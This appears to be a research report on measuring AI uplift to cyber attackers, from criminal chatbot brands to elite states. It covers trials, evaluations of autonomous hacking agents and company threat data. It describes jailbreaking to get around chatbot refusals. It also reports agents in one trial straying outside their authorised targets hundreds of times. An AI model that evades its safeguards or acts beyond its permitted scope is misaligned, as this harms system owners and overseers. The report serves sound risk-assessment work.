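Criminals also sell AI products to each other, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Sellers typically describe them as models without safety restrictions, sometimes trained for hacking. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these products but no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get similar or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (wording requests to get around its safeguards). Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024.

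Xanthorox is a more recent example. Its sellers advertised a custom, privately hosted AI that could write malware and phishing messages by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, which the sellers had connected to open-source software. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

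A business like this needs a supply of API keys, the credentials that let a program use a commercial model at the account holder's expense. Criminals steal these keys from poorly secured software and sell them on a thriving black market. Forum members increasingly complain that some sellers' offers of access to Claude are fake.

The right baseline for measuring Xanthorox's uplift is the mainstream model underneath it. The seller adds convenience, a way around refusals and perhaps access billed to someone else. By late 2024 forum users were reporting that most jailbreaks stopped working within days or a week, so a beginner might reasonably pay someone to keep finding new ones. But it would be a mistake to count each criminal AI brand as a new capability.

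### What states already have

A well-funded intelligence service has its own tools and servers, and often has access to networks it broke into years ago. It can also stockpile zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Its own researchers find some, and it can buy others from exploit brokers, who acquire them from independent researchers and resell them to governments. A stockpile loses value over time because a software maker may fix any of the flaws without knowing that a government was relying on it.

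An AI model that finds zero-days therefore adds little for an intelligence service that already has enough of them for its targets. It adds more for a service that is running short, or for a smaller state that can't afford to buy them from brokers.

Smaller states can also buy finished products. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns that spyware and remote-access software developed for governments or companies is increasingly for sale on the open market. A government that buys this software gets capabilities it could not have developed itself, much as a ransomware affiliate does.

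Contractors supply whole operations or the systems behind them. In August 2026 US authorities described a China-linked group called QTFY, which works for the private company Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, names China's Ministry of State Security and its military, the People's Liberation Army, as customers. According to an FBI affidavit, the customers' targets included federal agencies, the US Senate, hospitals and telecommunications companies. Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026) reports that Beijing denies the claims.

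QTFY ran two main systems. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable networks and devices and fed the results into a database that holds nearly a decade of them, so QTFY can look up who is exposed to a newly discovered flaw instead of starting a search. QTRouter hid where an attack came from by passing its traffic through hacked household and office devices, rented servers and commercial proxy services. *FBI, Other Agencies Issue Joint Warning on China-Linked QTFY Hacking Group* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the group used both zero-days and known flaws that victims had not fixed. *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026) reports that it also traded malware and exploits with freelance hackers.

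These systems worked for a long time, and AI is not needed to explain their success. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, writes that they let attackers into highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years. Uren is more cautious, writing that QTFY has supported the Chinese government since at least 2018 but that it is unclear how long the two systems existed. The security company Lumen had been tracking the network for a year. Another Chinese network, Raptor Train, lasted more than four years before the US government disrupted it in 2024.

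An AI model that scans the internet faster adds very little for a QTFY customer, but one that could turn the database's results into hundreds of simultaneous intrusions might add a great deal. Lumen believes QTFY paid for a commercial VPN service because that was easier than hacking and managing more devices, which suggests that labour is scarce even for a supplier like this.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that state-linked spies and criminals now use some of the same hosting companies, proxy networks and malware loaders, and Europol describes state-linked actors as ordinary customers of criminal services. A drop in the price of a criminal service can therefore increase what a state, especially a poor one, can do without AI. Criminals have also obtained tools that leaked from states.

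### Which baseline to report

An assessment should report a main baseline suited to the attacker, and then say how the result changes under a second one.

| Attacker | Main baseline | Second baseline | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource criminal | The best service the person could afford and join, with free scripts and tutorials | Working alone with a search engine | Chance of completing an attack, and the share of beginners who can get the service |
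| Organised criminal group | Its present staff, code and suppliers | The same group after hiring another specialist | Victims and profit per month |
| Hacking contractor or smaller state | The spyware, exploits and subcontractors its budget covers | Its own staff alone | Cost per operation, and targets newly within reach |
| Elite state operator | Its existing tools, zero-days, access and contractors | The same service with more staff | Staff hours per operation, and operations it can run at once |

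Comparing AI with the services attackers can already buy matters most for beginners. If AI is much more useful than a search engine but barely more useful than a $500 service, restricting the model will do little to stop criminals who can already rent that service, but it may still stop people who would never have found the market for it.

Each baseline also needs a date. To measure the effect of AI as a whole, an assessor could use the services on sale in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. To measure the effect of one new model, the assessor could use today's market, including AI-built kits. Outsiders cannot see an elite state's stockpile of exploits, so the assessor should give one estimate for a state with plenty of working exploits and another for a state that has nearly run out.

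## Randomised trials of people attacking with and without AI

People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, so a difference in their results may not be due to AI. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model. Apart from the model, the groups then differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

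AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026.

### The RAND trial

Participants had eight hours to attack practice systems. The challenges covered network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Half of the participants worked without AI, and the rest could use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

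Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the estimates for whole chains were statistically insignificant, so chance in who was assigned AI could plausibly have produced them.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, but helped less with the later steps. Such help adds little to the chance of completing a long attack. For the beginner in the earlier five-step example, doubling the chance of success at the first step alone would raise the chance of completing all five only from 0.24% to 0.49%. Onboarding may have more effect on how many people attempt an attack.

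The models also refused requests from half of the AI users, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore tested chatbots with their safeguards on, and people with less restricted access might have gained more.

### How much luck could explain

The size of the groups determines how much weight the 18-point gain can bear. Suppose the 157 participants split evenly into four groups of about 39, and that AI raised the novices' completion rate from 40% to 58%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from one trial to the next, is:

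√(0.40 × 0.60 / 39 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 39) ≈ 0.11

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 points, either way, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +40 points. AI's effect could be anything from slightly hindering novices to doubling their success rate. A statistically insignificant result from a trial of this size is therefore poor evidence that AI makes no difference.

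It is harder still to show that novices gained more than technical participants. The two gains differ by 13 points, but both are uncertain, and with groups of 39 the interval around that difference is roughly plus or minus 31 points. A trial would need about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 58%. It would need about 450 people in each of the four groups, or 1,800 in all, to have the same chance of detecting a 13-point difference between the two tiers' gains. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe their evidence for skill-levelling as limited.

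Recruiting more people would not have helped much with the harder chains, because when almost everyone fails a task, the results cannot show whether AI helped a little or not at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with the same problem, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the first group and five (6.6%) in the second completed the whole series. People with a model seemed more likely to get through the intermediate steps, but a pass-or-fail score for the whole series misses that difference.

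Control groups can also get unintended help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use a chatbot after hours, and that people who know each other may share what they learn. Any of these would make the measured uplift too small. A "no AI" baseline can make it too large, because it leaves out the services that criminals can rent.

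### Why speed among finishers is misleading

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without. Neither difference is statistically significant. Because these comparisons include only people who finished, those with AI and those without it may be different kinds of people, even though AI was assigned at random.

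In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices work without AI and 100 similar novices work with it. Without AI, only the 20 strongest finish, taking four hours on average. With AI, the 20 strongest finish in two hours, and 18 weaker novices who would otherwise have failed finish in six.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 20 | 38 |
| Average time among finishers | 4.0 hours | 3.9 hours |
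| Average time for everyone, counting eight hours for those who never finish | 7.2 hours | 6.4 hours |

AI has doubled the speed of the strongest novices and helped 18 more people finish, yet the average time among finishers hardly changes. Comparing only finishers could also make AI look faster than it was, if refusals made slower AI users give up and left only the quick ones. A fairer analysis includes all participants and compares the share of each group that has finished after each hour.

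### Other comparisons of skill levels

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) gave hacking challenges to 31 novices and 31 experts, first with a search engine and then with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as an assistant. They found no significant uplift and only marginal benefits for novices, and warned that their study could detect only large effects. Because the AI stage always came second, practice or tiredness could also have affected the scores.

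A later experiment dealt with that problem. It tested reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of similar difficulty and allowed AI help on one program, chosen at random. Participants could use models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers scored each person's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent.

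With AI, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from unrounded rates, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' rate did not change significantly. This is the clearest evidence of skill-levelling in a controlled cyber experiment, but it is weaker than the 98% figure suggests. The paper also gives the novices' rate as 0.06, in a passage that seems to describe the same unaided work, and the gain from 0.06 would be much smaller. Measuring points per minute also favours stopping early, since two points in 20 minutes is a higher rate than five points in 65. Finally, a significant gain for novices and an insignificant one for experts do not show that novices gained more, which would require testing the difference between the two gains.

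Hacking contests involve far more people, but participants aren't assigned to work with or without AI. In *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, Hack The Box, which runs contests and sells security training, compares 120 teams that supervised AI agents with 958 teams that worked without AI on the same 36 challenges in November 2025. Its figures show that among higher-ranked teams, AI's advantage was smaller in solving challenges but larger in speed.

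| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

That is roughly what one would expect if AI gave weak attackers new abilities and let strong ones do more in the same time. But the ranking comes from the contest, so a middling team that AI lifts into the top 5% counts as elite, and the bottom row doesn't measure what AI does for people who were elite beforehand. The best human team also solved all 36 challenges, so AI could not have improved its solve rate. The speed figures have the same problem with finishers as RAND's.

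Experience with AI may matter as much as experience with hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour university contest in which all of them could use an AI assistant. Participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot scored competitively, while those with intermediate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Participants were often limited by their own vague or incomplete instructions rather than by the model's reasoning. The contest had no control group, so it cannot show how participants would have done without AI, but it suggests that a trial should record both kinds of experience.

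### When an agent does the work

The RAND participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. RAND later gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung. Not every attack started from scratch, because one model benefited from progress another had left on the target.

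This makes the original trial's small gains a poor guide to what a beginner could do with an agent in 2026. If an agent solves a task almost every time, regardless of who uses it, everyone's success rate would end up near 100%. On the easiest chain, the tier that started lower would gain more percentage points. On the harder chains, where nearly everyone in both tiers had failed, both would gain almost 100 points. These are inferences, since RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves and didn't give it to a new group of novices.

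Models have kept improving since then. UK AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In the university contest, the best autonomous agent cost $96.32 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how agents affect the performance of people who already know how to attack a network. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired those with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person then had eight hours to attack a practice company network. Experts checked the findings and scored them by severity.

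The testers with AI scored 65.95 on average, against 26.75 for those without, and outscored their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without, a gain of 50 percentage points with a margin of error of about 26 points, ignoring the pairing. The trial had far fewer people than RAND's, but the effect was large enough to show clearly even in a small sample.

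These results suggest that experienced testers can gain much from AI too. Of the 20 pairs, 13 had sustained or extensive experience, and only one was at the lowest of the four experience levels. But Yu and colleagues do not give the gains for each level, so we cannot tell whether the most experienced testers gained more or less than the others. Someone working without AI got the highest score, 158, while the best AI user scored 135.

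The agent also worked alone for the same eight hours. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network. People got further partly by redirecting the agent. When it stalled on one target, a tester told it to try another, which gave access to the internal network. The agent working alone kept attacking the first target. A single run with one model is weak evidence that people are still necessary, especially since stronger models have managed without them in AISI's tests. But it suggests that human judgement can still add a lot when the attacker has a weaker model.

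Of the 13 AI users who got inside, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the unaided testers got in by another route, which no AI user managed to exploit. Attackers who rely on the same model may therefore be easier to anticipate, even when there are many of them.

The agents were also hard to keep on target. Fifteen of the 20 AI users strayed outside the systems they had permission to test, compared with two of the participants without AI. The AI users did so 505 times in total, and the others 8 times. Criminals don't work within such limits, but stray scans give a defender more chances to notice an intruder. Yu and colleagues did not score stealth, and nobody defended the targets in RAND's challenges. Sperisen and colleagues now want tests with active defenders, which cost much more to build and whose results would depend on how good the defenders are. Those tests would also need to run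 far longer than eight hours to cover the months that a spy may spend inside a real network. None of these trials recruited elite state operators.

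## Measuring what AI adds for elite state operators

To run a trial on elite state operators, researchers would have to recruit a government's best hackers, randomly give half of the teams an AI model, and count how many operations succeeded. Governments keep both the people and the results secret, so outside researchers are unlikely to be able to run such a trial, and even a willing government would struggle to run one.

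### Why experiments break down at the top

In the earlier five-step example, AI raised an elite team's chance of completing an attack from 59% to 77%. A trial would need about 100 teams with AI and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. An operation at RAND's OC4 level, one below the top, can involve 100 people for a year and cost up to $10 million. A trial with operations of that size could therefore occupy 20,000 people for a year and cost up to $2 billion.

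Researchers could test individuals on short exercises instead, but elite operators would pass most of them without help. If they already succeed 95% of the time, AI can add at most five percentage points, and a trial would need about 280 people in each group to detect a rise to 99%. Harder exercises leave more room for improvement but take longer. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, notes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a single operation can take an expert weeks or months.

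Researchers also can't reproduce these operators' resources, such as unpublished exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), intercepted communications and years of records about their targets. Leaving these out could bias the result in either direction. Operators without their usual stockpile of exploits would depend more on the ones AI finds, so the test would overstate AI's usefulness. But an agency could also connect a model to its private records, which might make the model more useful than any public test would show. Bengio and colleagues note that outside groups have reportedly built better software around some models and drawn more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests found. An intelligence service could do the same without disclosing it.

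Long operations are even harder to test. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, attackers currently need months to prepare a sophisticated operation against a hardened target, and may spend months more keeping their foothold. A spy discovered after a week has mostly failed. If the chance of discovery is 1% a week, a spy has a 59% chance of lasting a year unnoticed. At 2% a week, that falls to 35%. Researchers would need about 2,300 one-week runs in each group to tell these weekly rates apart reliably.

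States also want to hide their role in an operation. Investigators may trace it to its sponsor years later, which is longer than any test can run. AI could help hide the sponsor, because operators who use a popular model may leave the same traces as its other users. It could also help investigators, because the company that runs the model may have a record of the operators' requests.

### What models can do alone

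Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model works without human help. These tests are quick to run and cheap to repeat. AISI chose automated tests early on partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release, as a speaker explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

Anthropic spent about a month testing Claude Mythos Preview before publishing its assessment in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced 181 working exploits, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026). The earlier Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

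Anthropic also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of program execution in ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused only a single, less serious crash. Anthropic's researchers write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they worried most about the model's ability to combine such pieces into complete attacks.

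These results are more informative about less skilled attackers than about states. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The engineers gained an ability they probably lacked, whereas an agency that already employs exploit developers would have saved some of those developers' time.

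The value of that time depends on how fast the agency already was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies public flaws that many users have not yet patched. The patch shows attackers where the flaw is. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws tested and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

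Suppose a victim installs the fix after 30 days. A mid-tier group that takes 20 days to write an exploit has 10 days to use it, while an elite team that takes three days has 27. If AI cuts the work to six hours, both have almost 30 days. The mid-tier group's window roughly triples, while the elite team's grows by about 10%. The elite team may benefit more from freeing nearly three days of skilled work for other tasks than from the longer window.

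UK AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. UK AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Neither simulation had active defenders, and in the original tests the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

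AISI meant Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, to be more realistic. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with advice from the NCSC, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, compared with $429 for the older model. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations.

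The test provides less evidence about espionage. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have stayed hidden. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. All twelve runs succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and every run used the same network.

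Irregular's tests use real phones, databases and other products, without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. One let an attacker run commands on a server through a widely used database system. Another affected a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to break through.

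Two of Irregular's results matter especially for elite states. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol on most tasks but barely better at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. It also failed every challenge in the hardest band, which Irregular calls "Elite". The evasion score comes from a small set of short exercises, so it is only a rough guide to staying hidden for a year, but it is a reason not to assume that stealth improves as fast as the ability to break in.

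The failures in the Elite band are harder to interpret. In *FrontierCyber*, which describes the test, Irregular explains that it has to predict each challenge's difficulty because nobody knows the solution in advance. The predictions are imperfect, since Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges but only 14% of the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Without results from elite human teams on the same challenges, we can't tell whether a model that fails is behind those teams or whether they would fail too.

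Tests also stop distinguishing the strongest models once models pass nearly every task. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models' scores on a set of expert-level tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular may later add challenges in which a model must avoid setting off alarms, which would make its tests more relevant to espionage.

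### From a model's score to a team's gain

A model that matches elite operators when it works alone may add very little to an elite team, because it may find the same flaws and get stuck in the same places. Or it could multiply what the team can do, because the team can run many copies at once.

How much a model adds to an elite team depends on how often it succeeds where the team fails, which the model's own success rate doesn't show. Suppose the team and the model each succeed against 60% of targets. If they fail on the same targets, adding the model gains nothing. If their failures are unrelated, at least one of them succeeds against 84% of targets. If they never fail on the same target, the figure is 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points. In the trial with penetration testers, two unaided people got in by a route that no AI user managed to exploit, so people and models probably don't fail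 in all the same places.

A person and a model may also succeed together at a task that each would fail alone. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can understate the danger when a model gets stuck on something a person could easily handle. An elite operator could quickly fix such a problem and let the model continue, so a low score for the model alone is weak evidence that it would add little for a state.

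The number of operations is even harder to infer from a test score. At $168 per success, the $10 million ceiling for one OC4 operation would pay for GPT-6.2 Astra to complete Zero Energy almost 60,000 times. This suggests that the cost of running the model would not be the main limit, although no state has that many undefended targets like Zero Energy to attack. More likely limits are the number of targets worth attacking, the need to stay hidden, and the staff available to use what the agents steal.

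Researchers could try to measure how much time AI saves on each expert task without running a complete operation. To estimate how many more operations an elite team could run, they would also need to know how the team divides its time among tasks, which agencies have good reason to keep secret. If writing exploits takes 20% of a team's time and AI makes it 40 times as fast, the team can run only 24% more operations. If AI speeds up 90% of the team's work by the same factor, the team can run about eight times as many.

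In expert red-teaming, specialists try a model on difficult problems. They can judge things an automated score misses, such as whether the model's idea is new or one that any good team would have thought of. But without a comparison group, specialists can misjudge how much the model helped, just as the open-source developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Some red-teaming tests a model's safeguards rather than how much the model adds to an operator's capability. OpenAI, for example, describes internal and external testers trying to get around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Such tests matter for people who use the public product, but a state that stole the weights or trained its own model could remove the safeguards.

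Classified government testing comes closest to a real measurement, because an agency can give its own operators a model and let them use their usual tools. UK AISI's partners include the NCSC, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, so Britain has some of the connections it would need for such tests. But an agency that found AI had tripled its output would probably not publish the result, because its rivals would learn what it could do. A foreign service with different staff, tools and targets might also gain much more or much less than that agency did.

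### A discovery that needs a quantum computer

Some of AI's findings may be useful only to the richest states. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the attack (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026).

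The attack is itself an algorithm for a quantum computer. Its running time grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, so a powerful enough machine could solve some problems that were out of reach. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards the US government has adopted. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

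A criminal gang could do nothing with the paper. Even a state would need a large quantum computer and a target protected by one of the vulnerable methods. Such a computer could already break the older public-key encryption that lattice methods are meant to replace, so the new attack would help only against targets that had switched. A rich state could also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if better machines and a better attack become available. Publication also helps defenders avoid the weak methods.

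If a state's own AI had found the attack and the state had kept it secret, defenders would have had no such warning. A test that scored the model on the difficulty of the mathematics would give the same result whether the attack was disclosed or kept secret. It also would not show that, unlike this attack, the exploits Anthropic's engineers woke up to need no rare machine.

### Which attackers the safety thresholds mention

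AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Many of the cyber thresholds describe what a model can do without saying who would use it. OpenAI's top level, Critical, can apply when a model, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at this level in November 2026, and that AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating.

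The wording varies across earlier frameworks from three other companies. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mentioned an amateur, but the February 2025 version referred instead to a large fall in the cost of attacks. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes the network a model could break into and names no attacker. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated cyber operations as something to investigate and set no formal threshold for them.

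| Framework | What crosses the threshold | Attacker named | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | A new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal | None | Let the model attack a realistic network alone |
| Amazon, 2025 | Help with finding valuable new flaws and automating their use, beyond what public tools offer | Moderately skilled person | Run a randomised trial against public tools |
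| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Help that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | None | Compare the full cost of operations with and without AI |
| Meta, 2025 | Automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice | None | Let the model attack a simulated company network |

None of these thresholds refers to uplift for an elite state operator. That makes OpenAI's and Meta's easier to test, because testers don't need to recruit one. Google DeepMind's could in principle cover a state's savings, but a tester would need to know what the state's operations cost now. Amazon's suits the kind of trial RAND ran, though passing that test wouldn't necessarily show what a model would add for a more skilled attacker.

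Even thresholds based on ability can be vague. AISI thinks its results show that the Astra models can attack a hardened target. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and reported that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. They can both be right if they mean different levels of protection. A company could make its threshold clearer by listing the defences a target must have to count as hardened and saying whether a security team must be watching it.

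Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used vague words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions. Several also judged risk relative to competitors' models. If every company does this, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

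### Is an upper bound enough?

Policymakers may not need to know exactly how much AI helps elite operators. They could assume the worst plausible case and ask whether it would change their decision. Companies have already made decisions in roughly this way, without needing a trial with state operators first. Cheng and colleagues say that Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was a main reason Anthropic gave it to selected partners instead of releasing it generally. OpenAI reserved the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users.

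If an elite team already succeeds 59% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by at most 41 percentage points.

States may gain most from running more operations, and the number of operations has no such ceiling. Tests of models don't show one either. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and says that even GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. An assessor could instead estimate a limit from how many targets a state would want to spy on and how many stolen documents its analysts could read. But AI may raise those numbers too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest agents could analyse data inside the victim's network and send back only what matters, so the state would need fewer analysts.

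A company that made the worst-case assumption that every new model would greatly help the most capable states might have to protect its weights against OC5 attackers, and might keep useful models from defenders who need them. The assumption also wouldn't help the company decide which releases warrant these precautions, because every new model would exceed the threshold.

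## What AI companies' records of banned accounts and threat reports show

Companies that run AI models can see how some attackers actually use them, which tests of a model's abilities don't show. Every request to a commercial model passes through a provider's servers and can leave a record. Several companies search these records for hackers, close their accounts and publish threat intelligence reports about them.

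### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The sample excludes accounts banned for the same reasons but without enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers summarised each account's activity and identified the techniques used, recording 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

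Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds (560) used it to write malware, and 84% used it for some kind of help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement between machines inside a network. This figure doesn't measure how many attackers got that far, because some may have done this step by hand or with another tool, and many may never have attacked anyone.

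### How the risk score works

Each account received a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear bad intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to do the harm requested, and access through an agentic coding tool or a programming interface |
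| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences of the AI's involvement |

Claude itself graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to identify people who had built working malware but had no known victim. Someone with 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 55 under their method and zero under the traditional one. They state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

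The score doesn't measure uplift either, because no part of it estimates what the same person would achieve without the model. Part of the score even runs counter to uplift, because attackers earn points for skill they already have. For example, an expert with 30 points for threat, 15 for vulnerability and 20 for impact would score 65, and a beginner with 10, 30 and 15 would score 55, although the model may have helped the beginner much more. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored the full 100, but we can't tell from the score whether AI helped its operators more than it helped a beginner who scored 40.

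### Why the scores rose

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 23-point rise, because the margin of error is about 7 points either way if the accounts were split evenly between the two halves.

Better detection is a more serious possibility, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of the rise. It could produce the whole rise even if attackers changed nothing. Suppose 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use the model in each half. If the company catches 10% of both groups in the first half, it finds 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. If in the second half it still catches 10% of the low-risk attackers but 25% of the higher-risk ones, it finds 200 and 250, and the higher-risk share rises to 56%.

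The researchers also have evidence that attackers' behaviour changed. In the second half, more users with low or middling skill sought help with live operations inside networks, which had previously been typical of a small high-risk group. This is the study's best support for the claim that weaker attackers gain most. But the use of individual techniques changed only modestly. Looking up accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, and attackers still generally used AI heavily in preparation and lightly afterwards.

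Future editions will face the same problem. Anthropic has already used the findings to update its systems for detecting high-risk users, so it may detect more of them next year even if their number hasn't grown.

### Does skill matter less than it did?

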